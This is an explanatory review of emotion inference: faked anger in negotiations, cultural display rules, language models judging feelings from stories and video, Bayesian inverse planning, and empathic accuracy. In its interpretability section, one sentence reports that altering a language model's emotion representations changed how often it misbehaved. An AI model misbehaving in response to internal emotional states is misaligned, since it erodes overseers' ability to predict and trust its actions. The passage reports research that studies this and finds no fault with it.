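An observer who trusts private evidence over public should follow the notes. Students did so when the messages were happy, but not when the messages were angry. Van Kleef considers whether they dismissed the angry messages as a ploy. This would explain why they stood firm against a happy buyer who pretended to be angry, but not why they also stood firm against one who was truly angry and said so. Van Kleef prefers the explanation that angry messages frightened students and distracted them from the notes, and students who received them did report more fear. But the analysis covered only 68 students, and the pattern may not be general.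 In three later preregistered experiments on salary negotiations, with 500 participants in all, people conceded *more* to an opponent who felt angry and said so than to any other kind of opponent.

The other side in a negotiation may see that a display of anger is an act. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared *surface acting*, in which people show anger they don't feel, with *deep acting*, in which they work themselves into feeling it. In one of the experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, 140 undergraduates each watched a 90-second video of a supposed buyer, who listed his worries about a used car and offered $2,400 against an asking price of $3,500. In one version the actor showed no emotion. In another he glared and clenched his jaw without feeling angry. In the third he first recalled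 something that had made him angry.

Students asked the buyer who faked anger for the highest price, the neutral buyer for less, and the buyer who was really angry for the least. They trusted the faker less and thought the angry buyer tougher. A seller who merely ignored the fake anger would have asked for the same price as in the neutral version. Instead, the students drew a conclusion about the faker's character and asked him for more.

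When the actor deep-acted anger, he was angry, but about something other than the price, and what he would pay for the car had not changed. Students evidently recognised that the anger was real but thought it was about the price. Reverse appraisal therefore left them open to manipulation even when they read the emotion correctly.

Feelings are easier to fake when the other person cannot see one's face. Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry* describes an experiment in which Andrade and Ho asked people to rate their anger at the way another player had divided some money. People exaggerated their anger when they knew the other player would see the rating before making a second offer, and those who reported more anger received a larger share. Ho cautions that this was a single encounter and that repeated faking might not work.

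Other evidence on repeated dealings supports the caution. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies and finds that feigned anger brought little immediate gain, made the other side genuinely angry and reduced trust on both sides. According to WashU's *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating*, when participants later had $50 to divide with their counterparts, those who had feigned anger gave away $30.41 on average, compared with $22.11 for those who had acted happy and $21.13 for those who had tried to stay neutral. The researchers attribute the difference to guilt.

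### Differences in feeling, showing and reading

Suppose Tom works with a colleague from another country who stays composed when a project fails. The colleague may not feel upset, perhaps because failure means something different where he comes from. He may be upset and not show it. Or he may be showing it in ways Tom has missed. The model has a separate term for each possibility: how the outcome leads to a feeling, how the feeling and the audience lead to a facial expression, and what Tom believes about both.

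Most research on display rules concerns how people show emotion. The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook page *cultural display rules* summarises work by the psychologist David Matsumoto. In 1990 he found that Americans considered it acceptable to express fear, anger and disgust both alone and in front of others, while Japanese people considered it acceptable only when alone. In 2008 he and his colleagues published a survey of more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. In every country, people approved of expressing more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Respondents in individualist countries approved of more expression overall, especially of positive emotions. These surveys measure which emotions people think they should show, which may differ from what they do show.

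An observer who assumes the wrong rule will make a predictable error. Suppose 80% of people in the colleague's office smile at a superior's idea whatever they think of it, but Tom assumes that only 20% do, as in his own office. A smile should leave him 54% sure that the colleague likes the idea, but he will be 77% sure.

To test how culture affects the reading of faces, studies have to show the same faces to different observers. The 2018 review by Ong and colleagues cites studies in which East Asian participants looked longer at the eyes than Western participants did when judging emotions. They may do this because they expect others to control their mouths, though the looking times alone don't show that. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, and more accurately when the face came from their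 own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which suggests that some of it comes from familiarity. Accuracy in such studies usually means agreement with the emotion a poser was asked to show, so it is weak evidence of how well people recognise masked feelings.

Observers also differ in how they interpret a display they recognize as fake. Hideg and van Kleef had charity fundraisers show either real or fake happiness. Those who faked it collected less, but only from donors who scored low on *dialectical thinking*, a readiness to accept contradictions as normal. In a second experiment, fake anger reduced trust and raised demands only among low scorers. This way of thinking is more common in East Asia than in the West, although it varies a great deal within each. A person who expects others to be inconsistent has less reason to conclude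 that someone with a false smile is dishonest.

Display rules within one culture can mislead observers too. If women face more disapproval for showing anger, a faint trace of it on a woman's face should be stronger evidence of anger than the same trace on a man's, just as the public frown is stronger evidence when Maya plans her expression. But people judging the blended faces used by Mauersberger and colleagues saw faint anger more readily in men. They seem to have relied on a stereotype that men get angry more, without correcting for who is freer to show it, although differences in the shape of men's and women's faces could also contribute.

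Tom could learn the rules of an unfamiliar group by watching its members react. *Affective observation guides expectations about others’ emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes* studied observers who learned what reactions to expect in this way. Doing the same would help Tom better predict how his colleagues will look after a failed project. But if he sees them only in meetings, he will learn only what they show there, and he won't be able to tell from their composed faces whether they don't mind failure or are hiding that they do. To find out, he needs to see them when they think nobody is watching, or to know them well enough to ask.

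## Building the model for text and video with language models

Most of the models so far take very simplified events as input, such as a prize and its odds or a pot and two choices, but Tom has to work from stories and scenes. Suppose a friend tells him that Maya's landlord has sold her building and emailed to say she must leave by June, and that Maya read the email twice, put her phone face down and started humming.

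To infer Maya's feelings, a model needs a list of what she might want and an estimate of how often relieved people hum. A researcher could supply these for one story but not for every story. *Language models*, programs trained to predict text, can supply them instead, as one did in the burrito model, because they accept stories in ordinary words and have learned from a great deal of writing about feelings.

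Researchers use language models in three ways. *Direct prompting* asks the model for the emotion. *Appraisal-first prompting* asks how the person would have evaluated the event, then asks for the emotion. In *hybrid inverse planning*, the language model proposes possible wants and beliefs and estimates the probabilities, and the inference uses Bayes' rule.

### Maya's landlord, two ways

An appraisal-first prompt might ask the model to rate from 1 to 5 how much Maya wanted the news, expected it, could control it and could blame someone else for it. Without the humming, plausible ratings are 1, 1, 1 and 5, which suggest anger and anxiety. The humming should raise the first rating, but a middle rating of 3 would be a poor summary, since Maya probably either minds a lot or is glad to go. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds some prompts of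 this kind from appraisal theory and others from the Schachter–Singer theory, in which an emotion combines bodily arousal with the label a person gives it.

With hybrid inverse planning, the language model would list what Maya might want, then estimate how common each want is and how likely she would be to hum if she had it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What Maya wants | Prior | Chance that she hums | Product | Posterior |
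|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay in the flat | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 28% |
| To leave, but her lease ties her to it | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 62% |
| Neither in particular | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 10% |

The most likely feeling is therefore relief, with a substantial chance of distress. Because the assumptions are explicit, Tom can correct them. If he knows that Maya hums when she is nervous, he can change 0.05 to 0.5, which raises the probability that she wants to stay to 79%.

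### Comparing language models with people

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, built a test from a causal graph in which an outcome and two appraisals cause an emotion. In one story, Amy is applying to college. The versions vary whether she wants the local state college or a private one, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. The test has 20 background stories, with eight versions of each and four questions per version. Each question is asked with and without a picture of the character's face, for a total of 1,280 questions.

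The researchers gave them to 567 people and to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. They scored each person by how often that person chose the most popular answer among the other people, and each language model by how often it chose the most popular human answer. The table shows some of the results for stories without faces.

| What had to be inferred | Chance | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
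| Emotion (stories varying goals and control) | 25% | 64.0% | 62.3% (Claude) |
| Whether the outcome suited the person's goals | 50% | 86.1% | 88.6% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the person felt in control | 50% | 72.8% | 86.8% (Claude) |
| Whether the outcome seemed safe to the person | 50% | 70.3% | 60.9% (Claude) |
| Outcome (stories varying safety and expectedness) | 50% | 76.1% | 89.2% (Claude) |

A language model can score higher than people without understanding emotions better than they do. If 70% of people choose the most popular answer to each question, the average person scores about 70%, but a program that always gives that answer scores 100%. On goals, the margins of error for GPT-4 and people overlap, so that result is best treated as a tie.

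Asking the language models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average. GPT-4's agreement when inferring goals rose from 71.1% to 88.6%. Adding faces generally helped the models infer emotions, but Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the stories about goals and control fell from 87.0% to 73.1%.

The stories also left out the hardest part of Tom's task, which is working out what someone wants. They stated that Amy wanted the state college and not the private one, so a language model only had to combine her wants with the outcome. In the landlord story, it would also have to work out what Maya wants.

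### Newer models and real events

For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events, averaging about 95 words. The narrators explained how they had appraised the event, rated it on 22 scales and chose emotion words. Five other people then judged each of 500 accounts. Six language models did the same tasks, including the much newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike Gandhi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the narrators' own reports.

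| Measure | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Match with negative emotion words (0 to 1) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Match with positive emotion words (0 to 1) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

The two language models came closer than the average observer to the narrators' appraisals and negative emotions, but did worse on positive emotions. Models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. They had the most trouble judging who was responsible, how much control the narrator had and how certain the situation was. Responsibility was also the appraisal that best distinguished unpleasant emotions from one another in Ellsworth and Smith's work.

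Sun and colleagues also tested whether appraisals help a language model choose the emotion. When they added the narrator's own reasoning to the story, every model predicted the appraisal ratings better, but by this measure its choice of emotion words hardly improved. Results usually got worse when a model relied on reasoning it had generated itself. The match with negative emotion words fell by 0.055 for Claude and 0.103 for GPT-5.2. The generated reasoning tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have led the models to predict feelings that the narrators didn't have.

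This seems to contradict the gains from step-by-step reasoning in the 2024 test. Reasoning may have helped there because Amy's story supplies the facts about her mind, and the language model only has to put them together. In an ordinary account, the model has to guess those facts, and writing down a wrong guess gives the error more influence over the answer. If so, the success of appraisal-first prompting would depend on how accurate the appraisals are.

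Testing a language model against a theory instead of against people could also mark it wrong for answering as people do. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* used 432 short stories, set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship, to test whether four language models could choose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts. They did so 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. But when Gandhi and colleagues compared theory-based labels with people's answers for the stories about safety and expectedness, the labels matched the most popular emotion only 41.5% of the time, while individual people matched it 69.4% of the time. Three of the four language models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

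### From stories to scenes

Video adds faces, voices and timing to text. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 existing datasets into a benchmark of 20,114 items at three levels. At the first level, a model must identify what emotion someone shows; at the second, how it relates to the context; and at the third, why it arose or what others would think of it. Leading multimodal models had the most trouble at the third level, which contains only 3,564 items (18%).

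Luo and colleagues also trained a model to write out the mental states that lead to an emotion before answering. They first trained it to imitate sample chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it partly for the mental states it named. This improved results on every task and made the reasoning more consistent and more faithful to the evidence. But a language model drafted the sample chains, so the training could also pass on that model's tendencies.

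*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* uses 3,746 questions about 646 video clips to test the whole sequence from an emotion's cause to its effect on other people. In one clip, a shoe-shop customer tells an employee that he is going to steal the shoes he is trying on. The employee is surprised and anxious, but politely offers him a different size. This makes the customer more confident that nobody will chase him.

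People did much better than the models in a direct comparison. The models often took polite behaviour for real feeling. They also invented plausible events and reasoned from them as if they were facts. To prevent this, the researchers made the model list what was visible in the clip, then appraise it from each character's point of view using the four checks in Scherer's theory, from relevance to norms. Every later conclusion had to cite the observations or appraisals that supported it. The method beat all the other models tested on all five tasks and reduced invented facts. This suggests that appraisal-first reasoning can help when something outside the model's own guesses, here the visible events, constrains it.

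### Leaving the inference to Bayes' rule

The best evidence for hybrid inverse planning comes from work on inferring what people want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) simulates someone who walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one, passing up an open Mexican one. This suggests that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

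The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 possible explanations. When they asked directly for the probabilities, it gave the natural explanation 1.2%. With step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt, that rose to 11.9%. When GPT-4o only estimated how likely each move was under each explanation, and the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities, the natural explanation got 48.4%. In a second experiment with ten different routes, this method's results correlated at 0.94 with an exact Bayesian calculation. Smaller language models tended to gain most from having the arithmetic done with a formula.

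In a less artificial test, Carol is planning a birthday dinner for Alice and has watched her choose four meals. Illness or a lack of options kept Alice from eating what she liked three times, and the fourth time she chose Thai food. The hybrid method assigned 37% probability to her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for a direct prompt. The direct prompt favoured plain or comfort food because Alice had eaten it more often. The hybrid method did better because it accounted for what she would have eaten in each situation regardless of her tastes.

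On 300 questions about people searching for objects in a flat, the gains varied more. GPT-4 scored 34.0% alone and 67.5% with the hybrid method, while people scored 74.0%. But when the person searching had a false belief, the hybrid method scored 46.6%, only slightly better than GPT-4 alone (42.7%) and far below people (76.7%).

Bayes' rule can only compare explanations that have been proposed, so if a language model never suggests that Maya wants to leave her flat, the calculation can't infer this from her humming. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations, which the calculation would then treat as reasonable starting points. *AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the process by having a language model suggest values for every hidden mental state in the Bayesian model, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity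 in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applies inverse planning to multimodal scenes, using a language model to estimate how likely each action is. All three systems infer wants and beliefs from actions. To predict Maya's relief, a modeller would have to add appraisals and reactions, as in the table about her landlord.

### Structured programs with learned parts

A modeller can write those additional steps as a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices as it runs. The program can simulate what might happen, and it can also be used to infer which choices probably led to what did happen. *Applying probabilistic programming to affective computing* (2021), by Desmond Ong, Harold Soh, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman, proposed using such programs to model emotion. A researcher can swap one theory of appraisal for another without rewriting the rest of the program, then compare how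 well each fits. Neural networks can fill in the parts that nobody knows how to write by hand, such as the link between a feeling and a facial expression.

Each such program still covers only one situation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* therefore proposes building whatever stays the same across situations into the programming language. Its example is memo, a language that only allows models that fit a general theory of how people choose and reason about each other. The models of Maya's flat and Alice's dinner would then be two programs written in a language that encodes the theory.

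In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) kept the structure but learned almost everything inside it. They trained a neural network on simulated walkers to estimate each walker's desires and beliefs, then predict the destination from only those estimates and the current path. A researcher can therefore edit an estimated desire and see how the prediction changes. Replacing a walker's preferences shifted the predicted destinations to places that suited the new ones, and marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, although the effects were complicated. Training required the walkers' true beliefs and desires, which a simulator can supply but recordings of real people can't. The network also doesn't model emotions, so extending the method to them would require emotion labels too.

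### Appraisals inside a language model

Language models have no built-in variables for appraisals such as "wanted" or "someone else's fault", but they may learn internal representations that serve the same purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in ten small open models, using 6,800 short accounts whose writers had named their emotion and rated 23 appraisals. Simple classifiers could identify the emotion from the models' internal activity, and most of the information appeared by the middle layers. Copying the activity produced by one account into a model's processing of another often transferred the emotion too.

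The researchers then found a direction in the models' internal activity for each appraisal, removed its overlap with the others, and pushed the activity along it. In a model with one billion parameters, increasing "someone else is responsible" made the model answer anger more often, and reducing it made the model answer guilt more often, as appraisal theory predicts. But the researchers studied only stories for which a model already named the writer's own emotion, and they tested this steering in detail only on that small model. They also caution that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the models.

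Being able to read an emotion from a model's activity doesn't show that the model represents the emotion as a concept. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several analyses of this kind with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% by chance, even though the stories avoided naming the emotion.

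The steering results are more informative because Barenholtz's method can't test what happens when researchers change the activity. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises similar research on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model kept separate representations of the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, and changing its emotion representations altered its preferences and how often it misbehaved. These results show that emotion concepts affect what a model does, but not that it derives them from appraisals.

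### A theory or a set of scripts

A language model's judgments about emotions could match people's because the model has learned something like their intuitive theory of emotion. It could also have learned scripts, such as that betrayal makes people angry and promotions make them happy. Both explanations predict the same answers for familiar stories, so researchers have to change the stories to tell them apart.

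In Amy's story, being rejected by the state college is bad news in one version and good news in another, so a script linking rejection to disappointment would fail in half of them. GPT-4's score of 88.6% is therefore evidence that it took her goals into account. The rule "people are happy when they get what they want" would be enough to answer many of these questions, but that rule is also a large part of most people's theory of emotion.

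In a more demanding change, Sun and colleagues took cases where a narrator and an observer had appraised the same event in opposite ways, and replaced the narrator's reasoning with the observer's. The predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and a small Qwen model mostly moved in the same direction as the human ratings. Two other small models responded much less, though they had predicted negative emotions fairly well. So a good score doesn't show that a language model is using appraisals, though the stronger models do seem to use them to some extent.

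In the stories from *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, some language models predicted strong anger whenever a story said that a character thought the outcome was unfair, whatever the outcome was. Who was to blame hardly affected the predicted emotions, and the models were unreliable at inferring blame from an emotion. A theory of emotion that left out blame would produce both failures.

Language models' appraisals can also distinguish emotions too neatly to match people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked 72 people and eight language models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to rate 270 imagined situations on 17 appraisals, as if they were in them. A classifier predicting the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 for people and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the language models. The language models also agreed with each other more than groups of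 people did. The models seem to give an emotion such as guilt one typical pattern of appraisals, whereas people recognise many kinds of guilt.

This uniformity could mean that the language models follow scripts, or that their theory is more orderly than any person's. The comparison is also indirect, because the people rated how they would feel themselves, whereas Tom judges someone else. But a third-person version of the task made the language models even more uniform. A language model used in place of a group of observers will therefore probably understate how much observers differ.

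In experiments by Wu and colleagues, people's forward and backward judgements about Grace were consistent under Bayes' rule. GPT-4o failed a similar test with the restaurants. Asked directly, it gave one explanation a probability of 1.2%, but combining its own estimates of each move by Bayes' rule gave 48.4%. It evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when asked to reason backward. That test used an older model and was about tastes in food. Gandhi and colleagues scored the forward and backward judgements separately, so their results don't show whether the two are consistent for emotions.

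The landlord story would make a simple test. A researcher could ask a language model how likely Maya would be to hum if she wanted to stay and if she wanted to leave, work out the posterior over what she wants, and then ask the same model directly what she wants. If it gives the numbers in the table but answers that she is desperate to stay, it can estimate how her desires affect her behavior but doesn't use those estimates to infer her desires.

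## Testing a model against observers and against what people feel

A model of how Tom judges Maya's emotions can predict his judgments correctly and still be wrong about what she feels. Suppose that three months after Maya misses her promotion, Tom and several friends guess how happy she is on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average guess is 3, and a model given her wants, her expectations and the outcome also predicts 3. Maya, who has got used to her old job again, rates herself 6. The model has perfect *agreement* with the observers but poor *accuracy* about Maya, the target.

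Observers guessed outcomes from *Golden Balls* clips. Most of their guesses were wrong, but the model of these observers matched the guesses closely.

Researchers have tested agreement with observers far more often than accuracy about what people feel. Zaki and Ochsner (2011), in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*, observed that most work on how people understand each other studies the process and ignores how accurate it is.

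### Testing agreement

Disagreement among observers limits any model's score, so the researcher should first measure how far they agree. One way is to split the observers at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If the halves correlate at *r*, two groups of the full size should correlate at about 2r / (1 + r), and a perfect model should correlate with the full group's average at the square root of that value.

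If a model scores 0.75 and the halves correlate at 0.8, the model is missing something that observers share, because a perfect model would score about 0.94. If the halves correlate at only 0.4, a perfect model would score about 0.76, so there is almost no room for improvement. Low agreement can also mean that observers hold opposing theories, as they did about dwelling on an investment.

The next step is to give simpler models the same data. If one of them predicts the ratings equally well, the original model fails this test, however high its score. The choice of simpler model affects how to interpret a lower score. When Houlihan and colleagues removed inverse planning from their model of Split or Steal, it kept all 19 appraisals, so having fewer appraisals can't explain its lower score. Removing the social motives left only two appraisals, so part of that drop may be due to the model being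 less flexible.

The researcher then tests the model on new people and new events. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the model had fitted quirks of the original data. A test on new people alone is easy to pass, because the average of several hundred observers hardly changes between samples. Houlihan and colleagues also held out targets, but every event was still one of the same four outcomes, so a model that had learned only about this game could have passed.

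Finally, the researcher subtracts the average rating for each event and checks whether the model predicts the remaining differences between individuals. Without this step, a model can score well just by predicting that winners feel better than losers, as the version of the Split or Steal model without inverse planning largely did. The researcher also has to repeat the first step on these differences, because the test is fair only if observers agree about them.

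### Equations for people's own feelings

To test accuracy, researchers need reports from the people who had the feelings. Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, asked 67 students to play gambles shown as pie charts, much like the wheel of fortune that observers watched in the 2015 study. Each gamble ended in either nothing or a fixed gain or loss. After each result, the students rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated).

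A win of $56.70 felt better when it was unlikely: students rated it 46 when the chance was 9% and 36 when it was 94%. An unexpected win of $5.40 felt better than an expected win of $9.70. In a second experiment, with 47 people, either outcome of a gamble could be a gain or a loss. People rated winning $8 at 26 when the alternative was losing $32, and at 0 when the alternative was winning $32. They rated losing $8 at 3 when the alternative was losing $32, so a loss could feel better than a win.

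The theory describes the feeling about an outcome *a*, when the other possible outcome was *b*, as

feeling = c + d × [u(a) + g(u(a) − u(b)) × (1 − s(a))]

Here u is how much an outcome is worth to the person, s(a) is how likely *a* seemed, and c and d convert the feeling into a rating. The function g measures elation or disappointment at the difference between the two outcomes. This term has more weight when the actual outcome seemed unlikely.

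With the values that Mellers and colleagues estimated in the first experiment, g raises a gain to the power 1.16, and a 94% chance feels like 0.64. The predicted rating for an expected win of $56.70 is

1.14 + 0.35 × [56.7 + 56.7^1.16 × (1 − 0.64)] ≈ 35.

A 9% chance feels like 0.32, which gives about 47. Both predictions are within about a point of the students' averages.

The theory left less than 1% of the variance in the average ratings unexplained, but this fit is less impressive because Mellers and colleagues fitted 20 parameters to 100 averages and did not test the result on new gambles. They also had to change g between experiments. In the first, disappointment grew with the size of the difference. In the second, people mostly cared whether they had got the better or the worse outcome, so g became a step function equal to 29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse.

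Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how feelings build up over many events. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers' equation is

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

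where t is the current choice and the sums run over every choice j so far. CR is a certain reward the person chose, EV is the average payout of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble paid out. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly events fade.

Suppose Maya's baseline happiness w₀ is 50, the weight on average payout w₂ is 5 and the weight on prediction error w₃ is 8 (invented values). She accepts an even chance of £2 or nothing. The average payout is £1, so her happiness rises to 55 before she knows the result. If she wins, the prediction error is +£1 and her happiness rises to 63. If she loses, the error is −£1 and it drops to 47. The effect shrinks by a factor of γ with each later choice. The average γ was 0.61, so about 8% of the effect remains after five more choices.

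In a separate experiment with 21 people, the researchers hid the results of half the gambles. A good gamble raised happiness even when its result was hidden. Expectations therefore affect how people feel while they wait for a result, a stage that the wheel equation for observers leaves out.

On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. This can't be compared directly with Mellers and colleagues' figure, because they averaged ratings over people, which removes much of the noise. Total earnings mattered little. People's money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not change significantly, going from 60 to 54 out of 100.

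The equation has also done fairly well on new people. In a phone app with 18,420 players, all three weights were positive in each of 92 groups of 200. When the researchers applied the weights from the scanner experiment to people in their other experiments, the equation explained at least 23% of the variation for a typical person, about half as much as for the people it was fitted to. FORRT's entry on the 2014 paper lists a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021), as successful, with the results mostly confirmed.

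A more serious challenge came from one of the original researchers. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward and the chance of getting it varied independently. People's happiness depended on how the result compared with the chance of winning they had learned to expect. It did not depend on how the size of the reward compared with their expectations, although their choices did.

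### Do observers use the right terms?

Equations for observers and for people's own feelings look different but have much in common. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *a* has probability p, the average payout is p × a + (1 − p) × b. The prediction error is therefore

a − [p × a + (1 − p) × b] = (1 − p) × (a − b).

This is the comparison term in decision affect theory if money is worth its face value, g leaves the difference unchanged and people judge probabilities correctly. In the happiness equation, a gamble that pays R contributes w₂ × EV + w₃ × (R − EV), which can be rearranged as w₃ × R − (w₃ − w₂) × EV. Since w₃ was larger than w₂ in the experiments, people were happier with a larger prize and less happy with the same prize if they had expected more. Observers of the wheel judged happiness to vary in the same two ways.

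| What feelings depend on | Observers' judgements | People's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amount received | Yes, for most emotions on the wheel | Yes in the gambles, but not in Blain and Rutledge's learning task |
| Comparison with what was expected | Yes | Yes |
| Bad surprises counting more than good ones | Yes, for happiness | Yes in Mellers and colleagues' second experiment; Rutledge and colleagues' equation weights them equally |
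| Earlier events | Left out, since each spin is judged alone | Yes, for up to about ten choices |
| Another person's winnings | Yes, in Split or Steal | Yes, but the effect is modest |

Ong and colleagues noted in 2018 that observers' sensitivity to expectations and losses matches theories of how people value their own outcomes. In 2006 Deborah Kermer, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that gamblers expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but that the losses hurt less than they had predicted. Observers who weigh losses heavily may be making the same error about other people's feelings, so the match may partly reflect a shared mistake.

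Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, tested the last row of the table. In some trials, 47 people received a gamble that a partner had supposedly chosen, then saw what they and the partner each won. The researchers added two terms to the happiness equation, one for getting more than the partner (which they called guilt) and one for getting less (envy). These terms correspond to the two kinds of inequity aversion in the Split or Steal model. Both kinds of inequality made people less happy on average.

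Adding the new terms raised the variation explained from 39% to 44%. Removing all the social motives from the model of observers worsened its predictions much more. The comparison is loose, because the partner's winnings here depended on chance, nobody had betrayed anyone, and people rated only their happiness, which envy need not lower by much.

Observers' theories may also differ in detail from players'. The economists' account of inequity aversion assumes that people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that people who mind one more also mind the other more. Rutledge and colleagues found that guilt at being ahead was stronger than envy at being behind in most participants, and found no correlation between the two.

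### How accurate observers are

Equations like these describe what people's feelings depend on, but to test whether an observer can tell what someone feels, researchers measure *empathic accuracy*, the match between the observer's judgements and the person's own report. For *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed 14 people talking about emotional events in their lives. Each speaker then watched their recording and moved a slider to show how positive or negative they had felt at each moment. Then 33 observers each watched 20 of the clips and rated the speaker's feelings in the same way.

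Observers' ratings correlated with speakers' own ratings at 0.47 on average, with individual scores ranging from −0.82, almost the reverse of what the speaker reported, to 0.99. Accuracy depended more on the speaker than on the observer. It correlated at 0.21 with speakers' self-reported expressiveness, but at only 0.04 with observers' self-reported empathy. A model meant to infer feelings accurately may therefore need to link feelings to expressions differently for each speaker.

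Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, added 60 observers who had only the sound or only the picture. Accuracy fell to 0.31 with sound alone and 0.21 with the picture alone. Words probably helped most, since observers could learn from them what happened and what the speaker thought of it. With the picture alone, expressive speakers were easier to read only when they described bad events. This fits the idea that a public smile is weak evidence of how someone feels.

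Results vary with the task. *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits* (2021) reports an average score of 0.62, with a range of 0.21 to 0.92. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* (2026), observers' ratings of pain correlated with the targets' own at 0.65 in live video calls and 0.64 in recordings, so being able to interact did not help.

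A correlation also misses some errors. If Maya's feelings during a story go 3, 4, 6, 7 on a scale from negative to positive, and Tom rates them 1, 2, 4, 5, the correlation is perfect even though he always thinks she feels worse than she does. A single scale like this also can't show whether Tom mistook her guilt for anger.

Observers make larger errors when they predict feelings than when they watch them. People overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to future events. Psychologists call this error the *impact bias*, and *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* summarises it. Tom's guess about how Maya would feel three months after the missed promotion is probably an example, since observers also underestimate how well others recover.

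Part of the bias may come from a mismatch between the questions. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people asked to predict their feelings tend to predict how they will feel about the event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. When both questions concerned the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the bias is real. A modeller comparing Tom's predictions with Maya's reports has to make sure both answer the same question.

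### Asking instead of imagining

In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested the common advice to imagine being in another person's place. Doing so did not make people more accurate about the other person overall, though it sometimes made them more confident. In the last experiment, talking to the other person about their views did make them more accurate.

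Imagining Maya's situation may bring different assumptions to Tom's mind, but it gives him no new evidence about her to use in Bayes' rule. He may also fill the gaps with his own feelings. In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples’ smartphone communication*, Steinebach, Stein and Schnell (2025) studied 51 couples who judged each other's feelings by phone, and found that partners tracked each other's feelings but also assumed that the other felt as they did.

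### Is self-report the truth?

All these accuracy scores treat the target's own report as correct. Many tests of emotion recognition instead use a label chosen by the experimenter, often for a posed face. *Stable Across Time and Targets?* (2026) argues for tests based on the target's experience. Self-reports can still be wrong in several ways.

People may give the answers they think the researchers want. Rutledge and colleagues offered several arguments against this explanation in their study of guilt and envy. People took only 1.7 seconds on average to rate their happiness, which left little time to work out a suitable answer from the last five to ten events. They were asked only how happy they were, so nobody had to admit to envy. The ratings also predicted behaviour in a different task. People who were happier when their partner won than when the partner lost gave away 30% of a sum of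 money in private, while the others gave 10%.

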